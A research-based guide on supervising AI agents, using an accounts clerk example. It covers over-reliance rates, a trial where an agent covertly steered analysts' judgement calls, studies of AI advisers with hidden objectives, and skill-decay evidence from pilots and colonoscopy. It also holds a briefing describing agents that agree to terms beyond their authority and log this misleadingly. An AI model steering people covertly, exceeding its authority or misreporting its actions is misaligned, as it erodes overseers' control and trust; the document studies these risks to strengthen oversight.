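Suppose the clerk reviews 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. The clerk rejects 30 actions, and 3 of those are wrong. The clerk has then accepted 17 of the 20 wrong actions, an over-reliance rate of 85%, and rejected 27 of the 980 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 2.8%. The clerk approves 97% of all actions, which looks reasonable when 98% are right. The table compares this clerk with two others who also reject 30 actions.

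| Operator | Wrong actions rejected, of 20 | Right actions rejected, of 980 | Approval rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk in the example | 3 | 27 | 97% | 85% | 2.8% |
| A clerk who catches every error | 20 | 10 | 97% | 0% | 1.0% |
| A clerk who rejects 30 at random | 0.6 on average | 29.4 on average | 97% | 97% | 3.0% |

If an operator's decisions are unrelated to whether the agent's actions are right, the over-reliance and under-reliance rates will add up to about 100%. The clerk's rates in the example add up to 87.8%, only slightly better than chance. Judging an operator requires both rates, because anyone can reduce over-reliance to zero by rejecting everything. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers gives only the over-reliance rate, about 86%.

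These scores are unreliable when they are based on few errors. After catching 3 errors out of 20, the clerk could have a long-run over-reliance rate between roughly 64% and 95%, so a month of such results is not enough to rank two clerks. The rates also weigh every error equally, although paying a fraudster €40,000 is worse than paying a €12 delivery charge twice.

A harder problem is knowing which actions were wrong. The firm can find out whether an invoice was a duplicate, but the clerk also makes choices that have no right answer, such as whether to pay for a partial delivery now or wait for the rest. An agent can influence those choices without making an error that a reviewer could count.

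### A trial of judgement calls

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the common assumption that experts who work with agents still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption this way: the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, and the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

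Fifty professional analysts evaluated an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members. All of the analysts had experience in causal inference, the statistical methods for working out whether one thing causes another. About 40% of the members had enrolled, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or close it down. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour and then submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

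The analysts had to make four decisions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the options, and a competent analyst could defend any of them.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare their levels, adjusting for other differences |
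| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | By how much each farm produces |

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) that each of these choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip set its preference on the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions. Because the preferences were random, any tendency of the analysts to agree with them had to come from the agent.

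The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A rate of 50% would have meant that the agent had no influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express this as a 72-point effect, the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it (about 86%) and when the agent favoured the alternative (about 14%).

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. Disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, which implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when the agent agreed. In 77% of decisions, though, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent seldom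 explained why a competent person might choose differently.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 points more likely to make a particular recommendation when the agent favoured it, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the agent had no effect. The four earlier decisions probably affected the recommendation more. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the coin flips for those four decisions to predict whether an analyst would recommend expansion or closure. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An operator who reserves the final decision may therefore have little control over it if an agent has already influenced what goes into it.

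The analysts' own accounts showed almost none of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but when asked to justify them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Afterwards, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent had been assigned its views, and that analysts who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident as the rest.

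### How far the trial's results reach

The 86% is not an error rate, because both options were defensible. An analyst with no strong view lost nothing by going along with the agent, and saved time. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish analysts the agent persuaded from those who simply went along. The analysts were also new to farming and had no stake in a fictional cooperative. The clerk, by contrast, has firmer views about part deliveries and has to deal with the supplier afterwards.

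The study used a single task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less in the field. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which guards against choosing whichever test gives the best result, but only after 17 participants had started. They also instructed the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent might do less insistently. An ordinary agent does have preferences, though, since the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs without those instructions.

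Analysts who used the agent also did better work in other respects. Eleven of the 61 analysts chose to work without it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it. Because the analysts chose their own group, those who declined the agent may have differed in skill or effort, and the 55% represents only six analyses. Still, the gap is large enough to take seriously. Many of the analysts who used the agent may have given up influence over judgement calls in exchange for cleaner code.

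*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a smaller study, found a less favourable trade-off. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants, and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Those with more data-science expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. This doesn't contradict the trial's figures, because the smaller study compared heavier with lighter delegation among people who all had the agent, and an agent could reduce errors on average but still leave its heaviest users with errors they cannot detect.

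The evidence on whether expertise protects people from relying too much on a tool is mixed. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's trial, neither experience, self-rated skill, education nor trust in AI reliably changed how far analysts followed the agent. The trial had 50 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Expertise may help people find an agent's mistakes but do little to stop the agent influencing their choices. An expert who defers to a tool may also be discarding a better judgement than the tool's.

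### Having control and feeling in control

An operator can lose real influence over the outcome (operator agency), the feeling of being in control (which psychologists call the sense of agency), or both.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied how automation affects the feeling. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated plane. When another aircraft appeared on its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to carry it out. The experiment had four levels of automation:

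- the person did all three steps;
- the computer chose the heading, and the person entered it and pressed the button;
- the computer chose and entered the heading, and the person only pressed the button;
- the computer did everything while the person watched.

After each block of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The researchers also measured this feeling indirectly. When people cause something deliberately, the time between their action and its effect seems shorter to them, which is called intentional binding. So after every trial, participants estimated the delay between the command taking effect and a message about whether it had resolved the conflict. The real delays were 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds.

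With each step the computer took over, the delays seemed longer to participants and they felt less responsible for the manoeuvre. They pressed the same button in three of the four conditions, but felt less that they had caused the result as the computer took over the choosing and entering. If this transfers to AI agents, an "approve" button will not by itself make operators feel that a decision is theirs.

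The experiment was small and short, and the effect on perceived time did not appear at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues left for later work whether people who feel more in control also perform better. They also noted that feelings of control often don't match actual control when it is unclear who caused something. In the simulator it was obvious who had chosen the heading. But an analyst who talks to an agent for an hour asks questions, raises some objections, and types the final recommendation, so they can easily feel that the decision was their own even when the agent made most of the choices.

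An operator who has lost the feeling of control needs a different remedy from one who has lost control itself. A clerk who feels like a rubber stamp may be the last person able to stop a payment, and needs to know that. Another clerk may feel fully in charge after three months of releasing exactly what the AI agents proposed, so asking "Do you feel in control?" will not reveal the problem. The Transmitter describes a similar gap among estate agents who valued houses after researchers had manipulated the listing prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as heavily as they influenced students, but the students admitted it, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

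Satisfaction is also a poor guide to over-reliance. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Advisers with a hidden objective to promote a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, yet between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful. Unlike the agent in Anthropic's trial, these advisers steered people towards options designed to be worse, so this is over-reliance in the strict sense. People sometimes hand over their judgement even without being steered. In an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that users often asked it to decide for them, and that they gave above-average ratings to conversations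 with a higher potential to undermine their judgement. Those were private users, many of them asking about relationships or health, not people supervising agents at work.

Restoring operators' sense of control could even do harm. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues start from the idea that telling operators what a system is about to do could restore an appropriate sense of control and make them more willing to accept its actions. This helps when the actions are right and the operator can use the warning to intervene. If the operator can't intervene, greater acceptance lets more wrong actions through.

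### When deferring makes sense

Some deference to agents is reasonable, or there would be no point in having them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial at Microsoft in which security analysts sorted emails that users had reported as suspicious. The verdicts of analysts who used the company's agent were 77% more accurate than a control group's, and these analysts found up to 6.5 times as many genuine attacks per minute. Microsoft was testing its own product, but relying on a good system should work well for sorting emails, because each email either is an attack or isn't, and the firm can count how often the agent is right.

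A simple calculation shows when the clerk should check. Checking is worth the time if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal it, *L* the loss it would prevent and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose 0.2% of matches are wrong, a check catches 80% of the wrong ones and takes two minutes, and the clerk's time costs €30 an hour. A check then costs €1. On an invoice where a mistake would lose €500, it saves €0.80 on average, so the clerk can reasonably let it go. On a change of bank details where a mistake would lose €20,000, the same check saves €32. The calculation leaves out the skill that the clerk keeps up by checking, and it needs a value of *p* that is still correct. A clerk who never checks won't notice when *p* rises.

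An agent is more likely to be wrong when the clerk checking its work disagrees with it. Suppose the agent is right about 99% of matches and the clerk about 95%, and that they make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on about 59 matches in every 1,000. The agent will be right in 49 or 50 of those and the clerk in 9 or 10. So the agent's error rate rises from one in 100 overall to about one in six where the clerk has looked properly and disagrees. Always deferring to the agent would still produce fewer errors than always following the clerk, but a second look at those 59 matches could catch nearly all of the agent's errors. This benefit disappears if the clerk reads the agent's verdict first and adopts it, because the two then no longer disagree.

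This arithmetic doesn't apply to judgement calls, where neither option is more accurate. For example, whether to pay a struggling supplier early depends on how the firm values its cash and its relationship with that supplier. The clerk or the finance manager can hand that choice to an agent, but should know that they are doing so. Turner puts his name to an analysis only if he can explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. A clerk could apply the same standard to the few choices in a payment run that involve the firm's priorities. Handing over such choices also matters beyond the individual firm because, as IT之家 notes from the trial, many teams using one model with the same default preferences could reach a false consensus. A manager who asks three departments for independent opinions may get the same model's preference from all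 of them.

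## Which skills fade when agents do the work, and how fast?

A clerk's second look at a disputed match is useful only while the clerk can still match invoices. Suppose the agent is still right about 99% of the time, but the clerk's own accuracy falls from 95% to 85% after a year of rarely matching invoices by hand. Their disagreements rise from 59 to about 157 in every 1,000 matches, and the share in which the agent is wrong falls from one in six to one in 18. In the rest, the clerk is wrong. A sensible clerk would start to ignore their doubts about the agent, so fading skill can lead to over-reliance.

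An operator can end up without the necessary skill in three ways:

- Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. The clerk once knew how the firm treats part deliveries and has forgotten.
- A colleague who joined after the agents arrived may never have learned it. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, an opinion essay on medical training, call this "never-skilling".
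- The operator's mental model of the agent may be out of date. The clerk learned in spring that the matching agents overlook the currency. In June the supplier of the software replaces the underlying model, and the new one reads currencies correctly but confuses companies with similar names. The clerk has forgotten nothing, but is now checking for the wrong error.

Researchers have studied decay for over a century, mostly in people who stopped doing a task altogether. There is much less evidence on the other two.

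### How fast unused skills decay

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from about fifty studies in which people learned a task, left it alone for a while and then took a test. They expressed each loss as

*d* = (average score at the later test − average score right after training) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. The average across all the studies was −0.95, which is a large loss. The last column of the table converts each figure into a rank, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. It shows where the average person would now stand among the scores the group achieved right after training.

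| Type of task or gap | Average change (*d*) | Equivalent rank |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | −0.75 | 23rd percentile |
| Cognitive tasks | −1.15 | 13th percentile |
| Tasks scored on speed | −0.32 | 37th percentile |
| Tasks scored on accuracy | −1.00 | 16th percentile |
| Any task after more than a year | −1.27 | 10th percentile |

Cognitive skills therefore seem to fade more than physical ones, which is a concern for an accounts office. But part of that gap may come from how researchers scored the tasks. Accuracy declines more than speed, and they scored 95 of the 109 cognitive results on accuracy, compared with 50 of the 69 physical ones.

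Longer gaps generally went with larger losses, but the figures don't form a neat forgetting curve. The average loss was 1.01 after gaps of one to seven days and only 0.65 after one to three months, presumably because different studies used different tasks. The figure for more than a year rests on just three results. (The paper's abstract gives it as −1.4.)

Shallow initial learning should also speed up decay. Earlier reviewers thought the best protection was overlearning, or continuing to practise after first getting a task right. Arthur and colleagues found little difference between more and less overlearning, but only 30 of their results reported it, and those covered too narrow a range to settle the question. They found a much larger loss when the later test conditions differed from those in training (−2.07) than when they were the same (−0.94). The larger figure is based on only four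 results, but it is a reason to worry about a clerk who has to match by hand in software that has changed since they last did it.

Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It treats time as continuous, so it can estimate a rate of decay. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month on accuracy measures and by 0.06 on speed or mixed measures. People who did not use a skill lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

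These rates apply to skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. The dissertation behind the analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), excluded tasks in which people only recite a procedure or pick the right answer from a list. The skill in matching invoices is knowing what counts as a match, not moving the mouse. Using 6.5 months as a half-life for the clerk's skill would therefore be an extrapolation, and the true figure could be shorter if cognitive skills really are more fragile. Nearly half the gaps in the dissertation's main analysis were a week or less, so its estimates for longer periods rest on fewer studies.

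Some of Tatel's other results are more encouraging for office work. People retained complex, real-world tasks better than simple laboratory ones, and occasional practice at the task slowed the loss of accuracy. Performance after a break also tends to start low and then improve quickly. A clerk who can spend a morning relearning manual matching may therefore do reasonably well by the afternoon, but one who has to take over from an agent at once will perform at their worst.

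Both analyses found that accuracy suffers more than speed. A clerk who returns to manual matching might therefore work at close to the old pace but make more mistakes, which a manager who only counts invoices per hour would not notice. This inference is tentative because people can trade speed for accuracy, for example by slowing down when they feel rusty.

A firm can't use any of these averages to work out how much its own clerks have forgotten. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) describes problems in how researchers design, measure and interpret such studies, and concludes that there are still no definitive answers about how much skill survives disuse. The studies also measure complete disuse, whereas the clerks still look at invoices every day, which may be enough to maintain the skill.

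### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots are a better test of that possibility, because they work throughout their careers with systems that do most of the flying, and they are supposed to monitor those systems. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a flight simulator. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

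In one condition, pilots flew by hand using only the basic instruments. In another, they navigated by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which stores the route and directs the aircraft from point to point.

| Task without the automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the course by hand on arrival | 1 in 48 assignments |
| Hold the altitude by hand on arrival | 5 in 48 assignments |
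| Hold the speed by hand on arrival | 7 in 48 assignments |
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 in 16 pilots |
| Set the final approach course | 4 in 16 pilots |
| Identify the point for abandoning a landing | 7 in 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 in 16 pilots |

The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact, even though only 2 of the 16 ever practised with all the aids off. Their navigation was much worse. Only one pilot completed it without any of the errors the researchers recorded, and none had kept up beacon navigation. They still knew how to work the equipment, but mostly went wrong when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

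The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in all but one case, but many did not investigate further. When the heading indicator was faulty, 10 of the 16 visibly compared it with the other instruments and 9 diagnosed the problem. When the altimeter lagged, 12 relied on it and left their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

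Watching the automation every day had evidently not kept these skills sharp in everyone, though it may have helped those who paid attention. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when it did not, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This was a correlation among 16 people, so it could also mean that weaker navigators lose interest more easily. Because all the pilots had once trained thoroughly in navigation, Casner and colleagues infer that they lost some skill, but nobody had tested them earlier in their careers, so the researchers can't say how much they lost or how long it took.

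The clerk's work is almost all the kind of task the pilots struggled with. If the pattern carries over to accounts, a clerk who takes over from the agents will remember which screen to open and how to enter a match, but will find it harder to know which of three hundred open invoices is waiting for a credit note and what has to happen before Friday. The clerk may also notice that forty rejections look odd but not compare the rejected invoices with the delivery notes. To find out whether its operators are still competent, a firm would therefore need to test whether they can find the cause of a problem, since people can keep noticing problems long after they have become worse at diagnosing them.

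### Doctors with and without AI

The most direct evidence on modern AI comes from medicine, although the tools studied are simpler than agents. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma.

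Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. This let Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compare unaided procedures from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

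Other explanations are harder to exclude. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, more of them were men, and the reasons for their examinations differed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been examined. Workload may also have contributed, because busier doctors may look less carefully. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before the software was introduced and 1,382 from after, counting those done with AI. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

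A further reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with the software switched on, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026), compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so either it helped much less in these centres or something besides lost skill was lowering detection in the later period. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other doctors, said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

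A Norwegian trial found no overall loss of skill after doctors lost access to AI software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference well within chance. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Their lasting gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few procedures in the last phase. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

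The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may have largely ignored it, in which case it was unlikely to change their habits. In Poland the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 of their earlier level (range 0.53 to 0.89). The equivalent figure for the experienced Norwegians was 0.93 (range 0.76 to 1.12). A modest fall to about 0.8 would fit both results, although the two studies counted different things.

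Supervising agents is more like the Polish arrangement, because operators keep using the agents and occasionally have to work without them. If the loss there was real, it appeared within about three months in people with an average of 27 years' experience. That seems more likely to reflect a change in how they searched than forgetting. A clerk used to agents flagging mismatches might similarly check an invoice less carefully on a day when the agents are down.

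Much of what doctors have published about this danger does not measure performance. Marchi and Corbetta surveyed 118 lung specialists, of whom 73% worried that AI would erode existing skills and 83% that it would stop trainees from acquiring them. Few of them had much AI in their own practice yet, so the survey measures concern rather than skill loss. El Tarhouny and Farghaly's essay has no original data. The Polish and Norwegian studies do measure performance. So does a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which, according to Pedersen and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using AI. However, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss.

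### Learning the job alongside an agent

People who have never done a task without AI have no earlier skill to lose, so researchers have to compare them with people who learned it unaided. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial in which software developers used an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored lower on a test of how the library worked, and on average they did not finish their tasks significantly faster.

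Learning seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding, or kept asking the assistant to fix their errors, tended to learn little, while those who asked about concepts or had it explain code it had written did better. But the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more. They were also tested right after a short session with an assistant that answers questions. An agent that does the whole task leaves the learner even less to do.

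Learning with AI can also go well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection software later achieved better colonoscopy quality than those who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it is weak evidence. The result is plausible, though, because the software gives immediate feedback by marking polyps on the image the trainee is viewing. A trainee clerk gets no such feedback when an agent matches invoices out of sight.

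Whether newcomers learn the underlying work matters because people who understand a task get more out of agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate each user's expertise in the task and judge from the transcript whether the session had succeeded. Novices succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

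Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, whatever the person's job title. One of Anthropic's examples is an accountant who has never programmed in Python but can tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce, and catches the month-end case that the program handles wrongly. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded only a little more often than people in other jobs (34% versus 29%).

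The comparison is partly circular, because the model treated correcting the agent as a sign of expertise, and such corrections may also help a session succeed. Getting a program to work is also different from catching an agent's rare mistakes. Still, most of the advantage appeared between the novice and intermediate levels. If the same holds for supervision, an expert who loses a little skill may still be a good operator, while a newcomer who never gets past the beginner stage will struggle.

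Newcomers usually get past that stage by doing routine work, which is also the work that companies hand to agents first. A company may then see little reason to hire juniors. Suppose a company has 20 experienced accounts clerks, loses two a year and needs four years to train a replacement. If it takes on no trainees for three years, it still has 20 experienced clerks at the end of the fourth year, because people already in training replace those who leave. No one finishes training in the next three years, so by the end of the seventh year the company has 14. Trainees hired when the shortage appears would need another four years to become replacements. Recruiting from other companies would not solve the problem if they had also stopped taking on trainees.

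The numbers in this example are invented, and it is not a forecast. Agents may improve fast enough that the company needs only 14 experienced clerks, or they may help people learn faster. But each firm has an incentive to let others pay for the training, and the saving comes years before the cost. Today's supervisors learned the job by hand, so their performance is a poor guide to how well the next generation will do. Bainbridge made the same point about the first plant operators and their successors.

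### When the agent changes

Practising the underlying task will not correct an outdated mental model of the agent. The clerk whose agents used to overlook currencies can match invoices well and still look for errors in the wrong place. How quickly a mental model becomes outdated depends on how often the agent changes. A software update can make it outdated overnight, even if the clerk works every day.

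*Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) describes something similar in medicine. Doctors learn to recognise diseases as fairly stable categories. When researchers regroup patients by genetic markers or predicted risk, a doctor may keep all their skills but find that they no longer fit the cases. The article is a philosophical argument about diseases, so it offers an analogy but no measurements. The analogy suggests why experience can mislead an operator. The longer the clerk has worked with one version of an agent, the more confident they may be about where it fails.

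### Does it matter if a skill fades?

Losing some skills does little harm. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures in their heads, and their clients are no worse off. Van de Sande and colleagues make this argument about the colonoscopy study. They write that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps might spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is missing, degraded or misleading.

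The Polish figures partly fit this view. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per procedure), so they may have been missing mainly growths that mattered less. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the study was too small to rule out a fall or a rise of nearly half. It also didn't measure whether doctors had improved at anything else, so reallocation remains a hypothesis.

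The objection clearly holds for some of the clerk's skills. The clerk no longer needs to type in invoice numbers quickly, either to judge the agents' work or to take over for a day. But the clerk must still know how the firm treats part deliveries to tell a good match from a bad one. The need for manual matching at full speed is less obvious. If the agents fail and the payment run can wait until the next day, a slow clerk who relearns quickly may be good enough, but the firm needs someone already in practice if suppliers would stop deliveries the same afternoon.

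*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum commentary, proposes a stricter test: whether the person could still do the job without the AI. That is too much to require as a general rule, because an operator can judge some results without being able to produce them. For example, a manager can see that a payment went to the wrong company without knowing how to run the payment software. The test is safer to apply where checking takes nearly as much skill as doing, such as when deciding whether an invoice and a delivery note describe the same goods.

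Firms may not know in advance which skills support which judgements. A clerk who has matched thousands of invoices by hand may sense that a total is too round or that a supplier doesn't normally bill in the middle of the month. Nobody would list that as a separate skill, and the clerk might not be able to explain it. A firm could drop manual matching as obsolete and discover only later that its clerks had relied on it to spot suspicious invoices. Before dropping a skill, a firm could check whether clerks who still practise it catch more of the agents' errors than clerks who don't.

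## Does teaching operators about an agent's limits reduce over-reliance?

A clerk who can still match invoices has to choose which of the agents' matches to check. The firm could help by teaching the clerk where the agents go wrong, but whether this reduces over-reliance depends a good deal on what the firm teaches.

### Four kinds of instruction

| Instruction | What the clerk learns | What changes in the clerk's mental model |
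|---|---|---|
| A general warning | AI makes mistakes, so check its work | The agents seem less reliable at everything |
| A lesson on automation bias | People explain away evidence against a system they trust | The clerk's view of their own judgement changes, but not their view of the agents |
| A description of this system's limits | The matching agents compare totals and can overlook the currency | The clerk expects more errors in some kinds of invoice than in others |
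| Guided practice on typical errors | How a currency error looks on a real invoice, and how the agents present it | The clerk can recognise a risky case as well as name it |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 matches are wrong and the clerk has time to check 100 properly. A clerk who has had only a general warning has no reason to pick one match over another, and will find 2 errors on average. Suppose also that 12 of the errors are among the 80 invoices in foreign currencies and 5 are among the 60 part deliveries. A clerk who knows this can check all 80 foreign invoices and 20 of the part deliveries, and will find about 14 errors in the same time.

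The 2010 review of complacency and automation bias found that instructions did not prevent the bias. *The Real Risk*, a blog post from Virginia Tech Carilion's medical school, says a more recent journal article makes the same point about generic warnings. Neither source is an experiment on warnings about AI agents. A warning may still get a clerk who checks nothing to do some checking.

Warnings and lessons can also make people reject good output, so a study that reports only how many wrong answers people accepted can make a poor lesson look effective.

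### A briefing for the invoice agents

A one-page description of limits for the clerk might read like this. The figures are invented.

> **Known limits of the invoice agents**
>
> This page covers the five agents as set up on 2 March. The finance systems manager updates it. Stop using this page on 2 June, or earlier if anyone changes the agents' model, instructions, tools or permissions.
>
> In February we checked 1,000 matches by hand, and 980 were right.
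>
> - Foreign currency: 12 of 80 were wrong. The agents can match an invoice in dollars to an order in euros if the totals agree. Check the currency every time.
> - Part deliveries: 5 of 60 were wrong. The agents sometimes accept an invoice for the full order when only some of the goods arrived. Compare the quantities with the delivery note.
> - Everything else: 3 of 860 were wrong. Check a few at random each week and leave the rest.
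>
> The agents that write to suppliers may agree to things they have no authority to agree to, such as shorter payment terms, and log this as "replied to supplier query". We don't know how often. Read every message about terms, prices or bank details.
>
> The payment-run agent may list an invoice as "matched" when a matching agent only guessed that a document was missing because of a scanning fault. For anything above €5,000, open the documents.
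>
> We have not tested credit notes or handwritten delivery notes. Match those yourself.
>
> If something looks wrong, hold the payment and read the documents before you read the agent's explanation.

The page gives error counts because an overall score is hard to act on. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for educating users. It asks what 85% accuracy on a standard test would mean to an ordinary person, and suggests simple summaries of expected performance instead. The paper also notes that people are often unaware that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, which is one reason to send the clerk to the documents first. The page also describes what the agents do well so that the clerk doesn't re-match everything.

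Agents can fail in ways other than matching errors. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, describes agents that did not follow the task, wasted resources, exceeded their authority, misrepresented what they had done or treated people badly. A firm that measured only matching accuracy would miss an agent that accepts new payment terms.

The firm also has to test its own agents instead of just copying the software supplier's list of weaknesses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They concluded that the same model can fail differently at the same task under a different configuration, because what a person can do about a failure depends on how much the agent does between the points where the person is involved. If the firm stopped asking the clerk to approve messages to suppliers,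 an unauthorised promise would commit the firm before the clerk could correct it.

### Short lessons about AI

Most AI training is more general than this briefing. European firms have a duty to support AI literacy, and a short course on how AI works and fails is an easy way to act on it. Researchers have tested such lessons mainly in schools.

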